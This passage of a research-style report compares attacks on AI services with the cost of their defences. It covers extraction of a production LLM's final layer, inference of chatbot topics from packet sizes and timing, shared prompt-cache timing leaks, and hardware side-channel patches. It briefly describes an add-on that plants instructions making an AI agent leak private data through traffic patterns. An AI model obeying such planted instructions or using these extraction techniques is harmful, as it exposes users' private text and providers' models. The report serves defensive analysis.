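The experiment used networks with at most 64 neurons per layer, and Wu and colleagues did not determine the signs or extract a complete network. The remaining steps look feasible. Because these networks have 784 inputs and far fewer first-layer neurons, an attacker should be able to hold the other neurons constant and test one at a time, although similar weights leave less room for error. Protecting only the first layer leaves later layers as exposed as before.

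A developer who used Train to Defend in 2025 lost very little accuracy and gained about a year of protection against the published software. That could still have been worthwhile for a network that was about to be trained anyway, but it would have been a poor reason to retrain an existing one or to show customers the full numerical output when labels would have been enough.

### One layer of a commercial language model

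Train to Defend reports that nobody had demonstrated this kind of extraction on language models. The press release about the paper (NC State, 2025) points out that large language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks too, which can make these attacks seem closer to commercial chatbots than they are.

However, a different mathematical attack had recovered one layer of some commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the last layer instead of the first. To choose its next token, a language model uses the weights of its final layer to convert a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary.

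Suppose a model has two internal numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its scores for those tokens are 1, 0, 1 and 2 for one prompt, and 0, 1, 1 and −1 for another. The scores for any third prompt must then be a mixture of these two lists. For example, twice the first plus three times the second gives 2, 3, 5 and 1. An attacker who collects enough lists can work out how many internal numbers the model has by counting how many of the lists are independent. The attacker can also use the lists to calculate the final layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

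Commercial services typically showed scores for only the few most likely tokens, but some also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could use this feature to push other tokens into the visible group, correct for the change and gradually reconstruct the full list of scores.

With OpenAI's approval, the researchers extracted the final layers of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the number of internal values cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting the whole final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They later deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models.

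The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2016, researchers had already tested limits on what a model reveals, but eight years later these services still gave out enough to expose a layer. The companies acted once someone demonstrated an attack on their own products. Because they ran the models on their own servers, they could apply the changes for every customer without retraining a model or replacing a chip.

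### The distance to a whole frontier model

The final layer is a small part of a language model. LLaMA, a family of models released by Meta in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the version with 7 billion weights, the final layer turns 4,096 internal numbers into a score for each token, so it contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In the version with 65 billion weights, the share is 0.4%. There is no comparable shortcut for calculating the rest of the model's weights from its scores.

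Carlini, Paleka and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not work on commercial language models:

- Customers send tokens, so an attacker can't raise an input by a tiny amount.
- The models use other functions in place of ReLU.
- They contain components that the attacks could not handle, such as attention, which lets a model relate words to each other.
- They are vastly larger than any network that researchers had extracted.
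- Their answers have limited precision.

Some of these obstacles are weakening. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2026 on extracting networks with other functions and models that use attention, and several teams have improved extraction at low precision. But model size is still a major barrier. The largest network that Ito and colleagues extracted from labels had about 14,000 weights. A language model with 7 billion weights is 500,000 times as large, and the leading commercial models are probably larger.

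Even without the other obstacles, the number of queries would be a problem. At 30 queries per weight, as in the 2020 attack on a digit-recognition network, a model with 7 billion weights would need 210 billion queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take more than six years, and most providers would notice long before then.

The developer of a frontier model therefore has little reason yet to retrain it against this attack. It can limit what its interface reveals, watch for unusual queries and tighten both as the research advances. A company that sells a small ReLU network inside a device can't see the queries and may not be able to change the output after the sale, so it should decide before shipping whether customers need more than a label.

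## Timing and packet-size leaks in language-model services

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to protect their models' final layers, and providers can also change their interfaces when an attack exposes users' text. Two features that make chatbots respond faster have leaked such text. Engineers already knew the defences against both leaks from older systems.

### What an eavesdropper learns from packet sizes

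A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Most chatbots stream the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready, so the user can start reading immediately. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted packet is as long as its contents plus a fixed amount.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from the company's own service. The packet carrying "Port", the start of "Portugal", was 95 bytes, and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. Each packet therefore had 91 bytes of other data, which an eavesdropper could subtract to find the token's length.

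Suppose the same service streams the sentence "I need more details about your rash." Most tokens include the space before the word, so "need" counts as five characters:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| Minus 91 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The eavesdropper, who might be on the same Wi-Fi network or work for an internet provider, sees only the packet sizes, and many sentences fit any given sequence of sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) count 795,600 ways to complete "She has a ... and a ..." with one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun.

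The researchers narrowed down the possibilities by training language models to translate token lengths into text. Chatbots have a predictable style, and anyone can collect their answers as training data. One model guessed the opening sentence, and a second guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context. In their illustration, the guess for the sentence above is "I need some details about your rash," which has one wrong word but still reveals the medical problem.

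On 10,000 test answers from GPT-4, the attack reconstructed 27% of opening sentences almost exactly and correctly identified the topic of 53%. The success rate was 38% for whole answers and 28% for opening sentences on unfamiliar topics. News reports and Cloudflare quoted slightly higher figures, 29% and 55%, from the preprint by Weiss and colleagues. The final version excludes test prompts that closely resemble the training data.

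Judging guesses by topic is a generous measure of success. A guess about foods that help with weight loss counted as a success when the real sentence was about foods that help with mental focus. Cloudflare points out that the eavesdropper also has no way to check a guess. Its engineers reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied immensely with other prompts and models.

### The first round of padding

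Random padding disguises a packet's length by adding a random amount of meaningless data. Attacks based on length had been known since at least 2012, when an attack named CRIME used the size of compressed web traffic to recover secrets from it. A 2015 attack worked out the length of a user's password. Cloudflare writes that people had considered such attacks practical since CRIME and its successors. Yet when Weiss and colleagues examined the main chatbots, the vulnerable ones did not pad their traffic.

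The researchers began contacting the companies around 1 February 2024. Most acknowledged the problem and fixed it within a month. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. The researchers published on 14 March, the same day as Cloudflare.

To fix the leak, Cloudflare added a field named "p" and filled it with text of random length. In its published example, the token " a" gets 29 characters of padding and " southern" gets 2, so the shorter word makes the longer packet. The padding in that example averages about 19 characters per token, which, with the field's label, would make a 95-byte packet roughly a quarter larger. Customers did not have to change their software. Cloudflare also padded traffic that it relayed for other AI companies.

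Other companies defended less of their traffic. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and others padded their web chatbots but not their APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses to access a model. The APIs already sent several tokens per packet, which made the 2024 attack much less effective. Weiss and colleagues had succeeded only 18% of the time against OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Leaving the APIs unpadded was a reasonable response to that attack, but it gave no protection against an attack that didn't need the length of each token.

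### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft presented such an attack. They trained classifiers to recognise one topic from the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets, and did not try to reconstruct any text.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a test question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifiers were trained on 80 versions of the test question and tested on the other 20.

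The researchers then estimated how the attack would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic. They projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of those conversations for 17 of the 28 models, and half of them for eight models, both at 100% precision, meaning no false alarms.

However, a single false alarm in the test could lower the precision from 100% to 10.5%. The published figures fit a test with about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, so one false alarm would correspond to a rate of about 4.3 in 10,000. An eavesdropper who finds half of the target conversations would then have 0.5 correct alarms for every 4.3 false ones, a precision of 10.5%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives exactly that figure for several models at this detection rate, and warns that its precision estimates are projections limited by the amount of data. The test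 clearly shows that the traffic reveals the topic, but not that a government could scan millions of conversations without false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI added a field of random text named "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied the idea for the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service. Mistral's equivalent field is named "p", as is Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act and several never replied, but the researchers did not name them when they published their paper in November.

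### What padding and batching cost, and what still leaks

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both very vulnerable and hard to protect. The scores combine precision with the share of target conversations found, and random guessing would score about 50%:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
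| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups, or batching, worked much better on most of the other models. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the first token in a batch of five would wait 80 milliseconds for the other four, which few readers would notice. Larger batches hide more but make the text appear in jumps.

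Padding doesn't hide timing, and random amounts of padding partly average out over a long answer. Microsoft nevertheless says its fix on Azure weakened the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. This may well be right, because even a small loss of accuracy gives the attacker many more false alarms when the topic is rare. But the published results for padded traffic give only the overall score, and McDonald and Bar Or say better attacks could change the conclusion.

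A service could remove the size signal entirely by making every packet the same length. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) measured the overhead of doing this while studying speculative decoding, another way to speed up a model, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Several tokens arrive together when the guesses are right, so an eavesdropper can see the pattern of right and wrong guesses in the traffic. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, an eavesdropper could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with more than 75% accuracy for all four versions tested.

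Equal-length packets reduced the accuracy to 2%, the same as random guessing, but increased the amount of text data 230-fold. A 2,000-character answer would then take about 460 kilobytes. That is less than many photographs, so a single user might not mind, but a company that sends a billion such answers a day would transmit about 460 terabytes instead of two.

Padding also protects only the connection that carries it. If a medical website builds a chatbot on a provider's padded API, its server receives the answer, discards the padding and streams the text to the patient one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that most web frameworks have no built-in way to pad this second connection. They could tell, with 92% accuracy, which of ten medical topics a user of such a GPT-based chatbot had asked about. Of the seven common set-ups they studied, only the large companies' own chatbots, such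 as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had a full defence.

The attack also reconstructed the prompts and answers, recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The attacker first had to collect conversations from the same application, and the tests covered narrow medical and legal tasks, so this figure may not hold for open-ended chat.

*SkillWatermark* (2026) says that padding and batching have made the original token-length attack ineffective, and presents an adaptive alternative. The attacker plants instructions in an add-on for an AI agent, causing the agent to encode private information in recognisable traffic patterns.

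Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, they identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of request, out of six, 76.7% of the time. Groups of agents working together revealed even more, and the researchers could identify which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. But the researchers ran the models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts for the 60,000 exchanges. Their attacker also knew all the possible answers in advance, so the attack would probably be less accurate against a padded commercial service.

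### A fast reply reveals someone else's prompt

The second leak comes from reusing earlier computation. Before a model answers, it converts the prompt into a large set of intermediate numbers. The numbers for each token depend only on that token and those before it, so two prompts that begin the same way have the same numbers until they differ. Many services cache these numbers for a while and reuse them. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that on a data-centre GPU, the first token of the answer to a cached prompt arrived in 22% of the usual time.

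If all customers share the cache, one customer can use reply times to learn about another's prompts. Suppose a journalist pastes a long leaked report at the start of a prompt. The company that wrote the report sends the same text to the same service and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. They used two accounts, one as the victim and one as the attacker:

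1. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. The attacker sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and measured the time to the first token.
3. For comparison, the attacker also timed a completely new prompt.
4. The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

The test compares the share of replies in each group that had arrived by each point in time, and finds the largest gap. For example, if 80% of the repeated prompts but only 10% of the new ones had a reply within 0.3 seconds, the gap would be at least 70 percentage points. Without a cache, only chance could produce a gap. The researchers counted a gap as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests, and they set a stricter limit when they ran several tests. Each test cost less than $10.

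Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI's shared cache served a model that converts text into numbers for searching, not the chat model. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to address them. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations, before the audit appeared in February 2025.

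The audit proved that the signal exists, but Gu and colleagues could not use it to recover unknown text. An attacker would have to guess the prompt token by token, and the researchers could not reliably detect one extra matching token. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second measurement may detect the attacker's own prompt. Addagada cites three other attacks with success rates of up to 100% on unprotected systems. One needed more than 200 measurements per token, in a simulation with no network delay. The main practical risk in 2024 was therefore that someone could confirm a suspicion about a long text they already had.

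### The cost of separate caches

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from detecting another's prompts. The idea is familiar from processors, where partitioning the cache defeats Prime+Probe. Researchers had also shown in 2000 that websites could learn about a user's browsing history by timing the browser's cache.

Some companies had separated their caches before the audit. DeepSeek kept a cache for each user. Anthropic's model and OpenAI's chat model each used caches that were shared only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. These companies did not need an audit of their own products to adopt the defence, so the usual sequence, in which a defence follows a demonstrated attack, doesn't describe them well.

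Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the speed, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. *From Models to Services* (2026) says that separation gives up the main benefit of sharing. Which view is right depends on the customers. Thousands of people may use an application that puts the same long instructions before every question. If each user has a separate cache, the model must process those instructions again for each one. A cache for each organisation avoids much of this, since one developer's users can still share it.

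Later measurements suggest that separate caches can be expensive. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) cites tests of SafeKV, a system that shares only text it judges harmless. On a large Qwen model, SafeKV cut the added wait for the first token from about 50% to 12%. With a normal wait of 0.4 seconds, users would wait 0.45 seconds instead of 0.6. SafeKV also handled up to 2.66 times as much work as a system with separate caches. In the worst case, a provider that needs 1,000 GPUs with SafeKV would need 2,660 with separate caches, which would add $23 million a year at $1.60 per GPU-hour.

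SafeKV blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average, but it depends on recognising sensitive text, and nobody has tested its detector against an attacker who knows how it works. *CachePrune* (2026) also shares only text that it classifies as harmless, and *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates cache entries selectively. Addagada proposes sharing the beginning that prompts have in common and separating users from the point where their prompts differ. In a simulation, this kept an estimated 93% of the benefit of sharing.

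A service can also delay fast replies so that they look slow. The user loses the speed, but the provider still saves computing. Delaying only the first token is not enough, because the next few pile up behind it and arrive in a burst, which reveals the delay. *Mirage* (2026) therefore adjusts the timing of later tokens as well, and delays suspicious requests until they are about as slow as the slowest 3% of uncached ones. Versions with shorter delays still leaked information.

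### Where the delay occurred

ChatGPT had streamed its answers since its launch in November 2022, about 14 months before Weiss and colleagues contacted OpenAI. OpenAI then took up to a month to fix the leak. The four providers that acted on Whisper Leak took two to four months. These fixes were quick compared with replacing a chip, which takes years, and most of the time users were exposed came before anyone reported the attack.

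The overhead is hard to accept as a justification for that first delay. Random padding needs a few dozen bytes per token and no new hardware, and Cloudflare added it without asking customers to do anything. More likely, the providers had not thought of the attack or did not expect it to work, since turning token lengths back into sentences required a language model trained for the purpose. Users also bore most of the loss. Separate caches can make a service noticeably slower or more expensive, so providers had more reason to wait for evidence that the leak was real before adding them.

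A fast fix also protects only the traffic the provider changes. Microsoft responded in 2024, when researchers attacked its Copilot chatbot, but the models it hosted on Azure remained exposed until October 2025. Companies that had padded only their chatbot traffic had to address the same problem again about a year and a half later.

Cloudflare said in 2024 that it had seen no malicious use of the token-length attack. This is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because someone who only records traffic leaves no sign of it on the provider's servers. They can also keep the recordings and analyse them years later with a better attack, and padding that the provider adds after the recording can't protect those conversations. An attacker who times a cache, by contrast, has to act while the victim's prompt is still stored there, so separating the caches protects earlier prompts too.

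## What it costs to add a defence afterwards

Cloudflare could pad its chatbot traffic without asking customers to change anything. Fixing a flaw in a chip that customers already own is usually harder, and the cost has several parts:

- Software has to do work that the chip could have done faster, or avoid one of the chip's fast features altogether.
- If no software fix exists, the owner has to replace the hardware or accept the risk.
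- New versions of the attack appear, and each may need another repair.
- A hurried repair can crash machines or break programs that used to work.
- Attackers can use the flaw until the repair arrives.

In the one-year formula, losses during that wait count towards *L* and the other costs towards *R*. The slowdown is easy to underestimate because it lasts as long as the owner keeps the chip. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing, and a software fix slows its work by 10% where a built-in defence would have slowed it by 2%. The difference is $8 million a year, which adds $32 million to *R* if the company keeps its processors for four more years.

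Replacing hardware early costs the owner only the value of its remaining useful life. A $10,000 server that should last five years has about $4,000 of use left after three years, so replacing 10,000 of them then would waste about $40 million. But replacement helps only if the owner can buy something better, and after TEE.fail, no server processor on sale had the missing protection.

### The first fixes for Meltdown and Spectre

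Linux fixed Meltdown with page-table isolation, which grew out of KAISER and slows a program each time it calls the kernel. Spectre needed separate fixes, including manufacturers' updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor.

Gregg (2018), in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, wrote that the Meltdown patches caused the largest kernel slowdowns he had ever seen. Gregg, who worked at Netflix, expected the company to lose between 0.1% and 6% of performance, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018). He put the overhead at about 2% for 50,000 kernel calls a second on each processor, and more at higher rates. That is 400 nanoseconds per call, or 1,200 cycles at 3 billion cycles a second, several times the few hundred cycles estimated in 2017.

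Others measured the early fixes on very different programs. In *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga*, Datadog averaged measurements from the servers it monitors for its customers. Simakov, Innus and colleagues (2018) tested scientific computing in *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications*. Red Hat (2018), which sells a version of Linux, reported on databases. Vertica, which makes database software, tested the full set of fixes.

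| What they measured | Effect of the fixes |
|---|---|
| Average server | Under 1% more of total processor time |
| Scientific programs on one machine | 2% to 3% slower |
| Scientific programs spread over several machines | 5% to 11% slower |
| Transaction databases and programs that often call the kernel | 8% to 19% slower |
| Worst-affected functions in the scientific tests | Up to 74% slower |
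| Vertica's worst case | Up to three times the running time |

The average loss can be small even when a few servers lose a lot. If 95 servers lose nothing and five lose 19%, the average loss is 0.95%. But if the 19% is a loss of speed, the owner of those five has to buy almost a quarter more capacity to do the same work.

The slowdown from a fix can vary widely even within one product. MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI* compares two storage engines, the parts of a database that read and write its tables. With the Meltdown fix, programs that scanned whole tables could slow down heavily on the older engine, MyISAM. On the other, Aria, the largest test took 6.34 seconds without the fix and 6.30 seconds with it. MariaDB advised affected customers to switch engines, which would avoid a permanent slowdown but require them to move their data.

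Some owners gained little from the fixes, but their machines slowed down anyway. In *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) studied supercomputing at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and found the performance penalties hard to avoid even on dedicated systems where security matters less.

### Crashes and delays

Linux's developers had not quite finished their changes when the flaws became public, according to Vertica. Intel's first microcode updates then made many machines unstable. Intel called the problem "increased reboots", and Vertica heard from customers whose systems had crashed.

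Red Hat withdrew the updates from its packages. Nordeus, a games company testing the fixes on its databases, pointed out that this left the latest versions of Red Hat's Linux and the related CentOS vulnerable to Spectre until Intel supplied a better fix. Customers who had installed every update promptly therefore had crashes and were still not fully protected after the withdrawal.

Early measurements also included the effects of hurried patches. On Datadog's servers, time spent in the kernel began to rise on 3 January 2018, the day the flaws became public, and returned to normal nine days later. Datadog thinks improved patches brought it back down. A company that measured only in the first week would have overestimated the permanent slowdown.

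### What newer chips made unnecessary

In *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022) studied how the overhead of such defences changed as manufacturers released new processors. They tested five Intel and three AMD processors from 2014 to 2021. They ran each with Linux's default fixes, then turned the fixes off one after another to measure the overhead of each. Behrens's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), describes the experiments in detail.

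| Type of program | Overhead on older Intel chips | Overhead on the newest Intel chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that constantly call the kernel | Over 30% | Under 3% |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | 15% to 25% | 15% to 25% |
| Heavy calculation | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The first row improved mainly because newer chips don't need the fixes that slow performance most. Only the two oldest Intel processors needed page-table isolation. Linux leaves it off on the later Intel chips and on AMD's, which don't have the flaw it fixes.

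JavaScript's overhead did not fall, because it comes from other flaws that even the newest chips still had. One of them is the first version of Spectre, in which a processor guesses that a program will pass a safety check and reads past the end of a list. Firefox adds an instruction before every access to a list, so that the processor reads a harmless entry if it guesses wrong. The instruction takes very little time, but it makes the processor wait for the length of the list, and the test program accesses lists many millions of times.

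A fix in the chip can cut the overhead about tenfold, but only for flaws that chipmakers have fixed and for customers who buy the new chip. For older processors, Behrens and several colleagues designed an experimental operating system named Ward. It handles many kernel calls with a memory map that contains only the calling program's own data, so these calls can't leak other data and Ward can skip some of the fixes. Ward removes up to half of the overhead on these processors, but owners would have to switch to a new kernel.

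One fix even made some programs faster. Linux used to delay saving certain registers when it switched between programs, because the next program might not need them. The LazyFP attack could read the values left in those registers, so Linux began to save them at every switch. Modern processors have special instructions for this, which often take less time than handling the delayed save did.

### A fix that most programs go without

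In May 2018, researchers announced another attack, Speculative Store Bypass. When a program writes to memory and soon after reads from it, the processor may guess that the two addresses differ and do the read first. If the guess is wrong, the processor briefly works with old data, which may be secret.

The only available fix is a processor setting that disables this shortcut. The setting slows programs severely and the attack is difficult to carry out, so Linux left the setting off for most programs. It was on by default only for programs that used seccomp, a feature for restricting what a program may do. Firefox uses seccomp, so it slowed down. Behrens and colleagues also forced the setting on for programs that do heavy calculation. The default fixes had hardly affected these programs, but the setting slowed them significantly.

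In January 2022, Linux 5.16 stopped turning the setting on for seccomp programs. A program can still request it, but Firefox did not do so in any version released by the time of Behrens's thesis. Intel had reserved a way for a processor to report that it no longer has the flaw, but almost four years after the announcement, Behrens knew of no chip from either company that did so.

### A retrofit for Google's Edge TPU

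Owners of a neural-network chip can sometimes add a defence by changing the network instead of the chip. Google's Edge TPU, which runs networks inside devices, supports a fixed set of operations, so its owners can't add masking or the random skipping that MACPruning needs. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) vary the weights without modifying the chip or its built-in software. They train several versions of each layer, and the device chooses among them at random each time it runs the network.

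Training works as follows:

1. The developer gives each layer several sets of weights, for example two.
2. For each small batch of training examples, the software picks one version of every layer at random and runs the batch through that combination.
3. It adjusts only the weights it has just used, to reduce errors and to make the versions of each layer less alike.

Three layers with two versions each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible networks, all trained to give nearly the same answers. An attacker who collects many traces can no longer assume that the same weights produced them all.

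The device then needs a way to choose between the versions of a weight, but the Edge TPU has no "if" instruction. Kurian and colleagues use multiplication instead. Suppose the three versions are 5, 7 and 4, and the device must select the second. It multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results, which gives 7.

This works for fully connected layers but not for convolutional ones. The software that prepares a network for the Edge TPU accepts a convolution only if its weights are fixed in advance, so the chip can't select them while it runs. Instead, it has to run the convolution with every version of the weights, in random order, multiply the unwanted results by 0 and keep the remaining one. With three versions, it discards two-thirds of that work.

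### Testing for leaks

To find out whether this hides the weights, Kurian and colleagues used a standard test called Test Vector Leakage Assessment. They recorded one set of traces while the network processed the same input repeatedly and another while it processed random inputs. For each moment in the traces, they calculated

*t* = (difference between the two average signals) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂),

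where *v* is the variance of each set, a measure of how much its traces differ from each other, and *n* is the number of traces in it. The usual threshold is 4.5. Without a leak, chance alone would take the score that far from zero only about seven times in a million at any one moment.

Suppose the averages differ by 0.2, and each set has 10,000 traces and a variance of 4. The score is 7.1, so the test detects a leak. If random weights raise the variance to 16, the score falls to 3.5 and the device passes. But with 40,000 traces in each set, the score returns to 7.1. A pass means that the test found no leak with that many traces, and an attacker may be able to collect more.

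Most of the measured scores stayed far above the threshold:

| Network | Layer | Highest score without the defence | Highest score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition, two versions | First | 155 | 152 |
| Digit recognition, two versions | Second | 312 | 101 |
| EfficientNet, three versions | First | 511 | 146 |
| EfficientNet, three versions | Second | 285 | 146 |

The best result came from a digit network with eight versions of each layer and a much stronger push to make them different. Most of the second layer's scores were below 4.5, with a peak just above it, but the first layer's scores still peaked at 42. This experiment used 20,000 traces in total, while the one with two versions used 100,000. The score should grow with the square root of the number of traces, so with 100,000 the two peaks would be about 10 and 94.

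The first layer's score is hard to interpret. The test varies the inputs, which this layer handles directly and the defence doesn't hide, so some of the signal may be unrelated to the weights. But attackers usually start with this layer, and Kurian and colleagues report leakage scores without reporting an attempt to extract weights from a protected network. An attacker could also recover just one version of each layer, because any combination of versions works.

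### What the retrofit costs, and what a built-in defence could avoid

Accuracy hardly changed, with a largest loss of 1.3 percentage points, but the other overheads were substantial:

| Network | Versions | Accuracy (percentage points) | Training time | Running time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 2 | +0.6 | 1.9× | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| Digit recognition | 8 | −0.5 | 30.1× | 5.1× | 4.3× |
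| Small image network | 2 | −0.5 | 2.4× | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 | 2.7× | 3.2× | 1.04× |

Kurian and colleagues say the overhead grows in proportion to the number of versions, but training time in their table grows faster. This is probably because training compares every pair of versions, and eight versions make 28 pairs.

They recommend protecting only the most vulnerable layers to save time, as they did with EfficientNet. This kept the network small but slowed it down. Classifying a picture took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5, so a camera that could have handled 51 pictures a second would manage 16. The extra convolutions can't account for the whole slowdown. Even if the first two layers had originally taken all 19.5 milliseconds, running them two more times would have added only 39, and the actual increase was 42.5. Selecting and combining the results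 must also add time.

A chip that could choose weights while running would avoid most of this overhead. It would still store every version of the weights, which took only 4% more space for EfficientNet, but it would run one convolution instead of three. Kurian and colleagues also expect lower overhead on chips with built-in conditional instructions. These instructions have many other uses, so a designer could justify including them without knowing which attack would come.

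Building in a complete defence can also take a lot of energy, however. The masked chip from MIT used 5.5 times the energy of an unprotected one. If the Edge TPU draws the same power throughout, the EfficientNet retrofit would use about 3.2 times the energy of the unprotected version. But the masked chip withstood an attack using more than 2 million traces, while the protected EfficientNet clearly failed the leakage test with 20,000. For devices already on sale, the practical alternatives to this retrofit are to keep attackers away or replace the chip.

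### Fixes that miss the next attack

Engineers who add a defence after a demonstration know exactly which attack to stop, but their defence may not stop others. SimBreak exposed this problem in a defence for neural networks, and processor makers have had it repeatedly. Hu, He and Lee (2023), in *SoK*, list 23 variants of speculative attacks published between January 2018 and September 2020. They write that software fixes usually work against only one attack, so new attacks need new patches, and that some fixes make code run two to eight times slower.

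Page-table isolation, for example, doesn't stop a later group of attacks, Microarchitectural Data Sampling, which read leftover data from small buffers inside the processor. Linux now clears those buffers whenever the processor switches between programs and the kernel. A 2019 Intel chip that Behrens tested had a built-in fix for Meltdown but still needed the buffers cleared in software.

Developers also revise fixes they have already released. Red Hat's *Speculative Execution Exploit Performance Impacts* reports a second set of measurements, made after Linux adopted a faster defence against one version of Spectre. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019) searched for attacks methodically, instead of waiting for each to appear, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*. They found new variants, and defences that slowed computers down without fully working.

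A broader defence would block a step that many attacks share. Hu and colleagues divide speculative attacks into six steps, from preparing the processor to reading the leaked signal, and describe 20 proposed hardware features that block a step or reduce the overhead of blocking it. For instance, a chip that prevents secret data from affecting the cache stops every attack that leaks data through the cache, whichever wrong guess by the processor started it.

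Doing the same in software adds a lot of overhead. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a talk summary from the Linux Plumbers Conference, says that complete protection for virtual machines would require clearing several buffers very often and pausing neighbouring processor cores. The speakers considered that overhead unacceptable in realistic use. They proposed keeping sensitive data out of the kernel's memory map most of the time, an approach similar to Ward's.

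### Fixes that slow down people at little risk

The opposite mistake is to apply a broad fix to everyone and leave it in place. In 2025, Intel and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, agreed to drop Spectre fixes from the software that runs general calculations on Intel's GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* reports gains of up to 20%. A program that runs 20% faster without a fix was running about 17% slower with it.

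Intel and Canonical reasoned that Ubuntu's kernel already protected against Spectre, so a second layer of protection in Intel's compute runtime added too little security to justify the slowdown. Intel's published builds already left that layer out. Users who run a modified kernel without the Spectre patches see a warning. *intel-compute-runtime* (McKee, 2025) records the removal for one version of Ubuntu in a single line, and Canonical accepted it as a proposed update on 2 July.

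Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with the decision because these attacks are hard to get working and attackers have much easier options. Clive Robinson, one of his readers, objected that this assumes researchers have already found all the important attacks. Canonical acknowledged that removing the fixes might expose unknown weaknesses. The objection would be stronger if Canonical had also removed the kernel's protection, but it removed only a second layer against a known attack, along with any protection that layer happened to provide against others.

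Linux's developers have since made such choices easier for administrators. AMD's *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), presented at a conference, reported that Linux was handling about 15 processor flaws and that few people understood them or knew when to worry. It proposed letting administrators choose defences by the type of attack they face instead of by individual flaw. Linus Torvalds, who oversees Linux, accepted the second part of this work on 30 July 2025, according to the feature's *History log*.

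Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* describes five groups of fixes:

| Route of the attack | When an administrator might turn the fixes off | Default |
|---|---|---|
| From a program to the kernel | The machine runs no untrusted programs | On |
| From one program to another | The machine runs no untrusted programs | On |
| From a virtual machine to its host | The host runs no untrusted virtual machines | On if the kernel can host virtual machines |
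| From one virtual machine to another | The host runs no untrusted virtual machines, or only one machine | On if the kernel can host virtual machines |
| Between programs sharing a processor core | Untrusted programs never share a core | Partly on |

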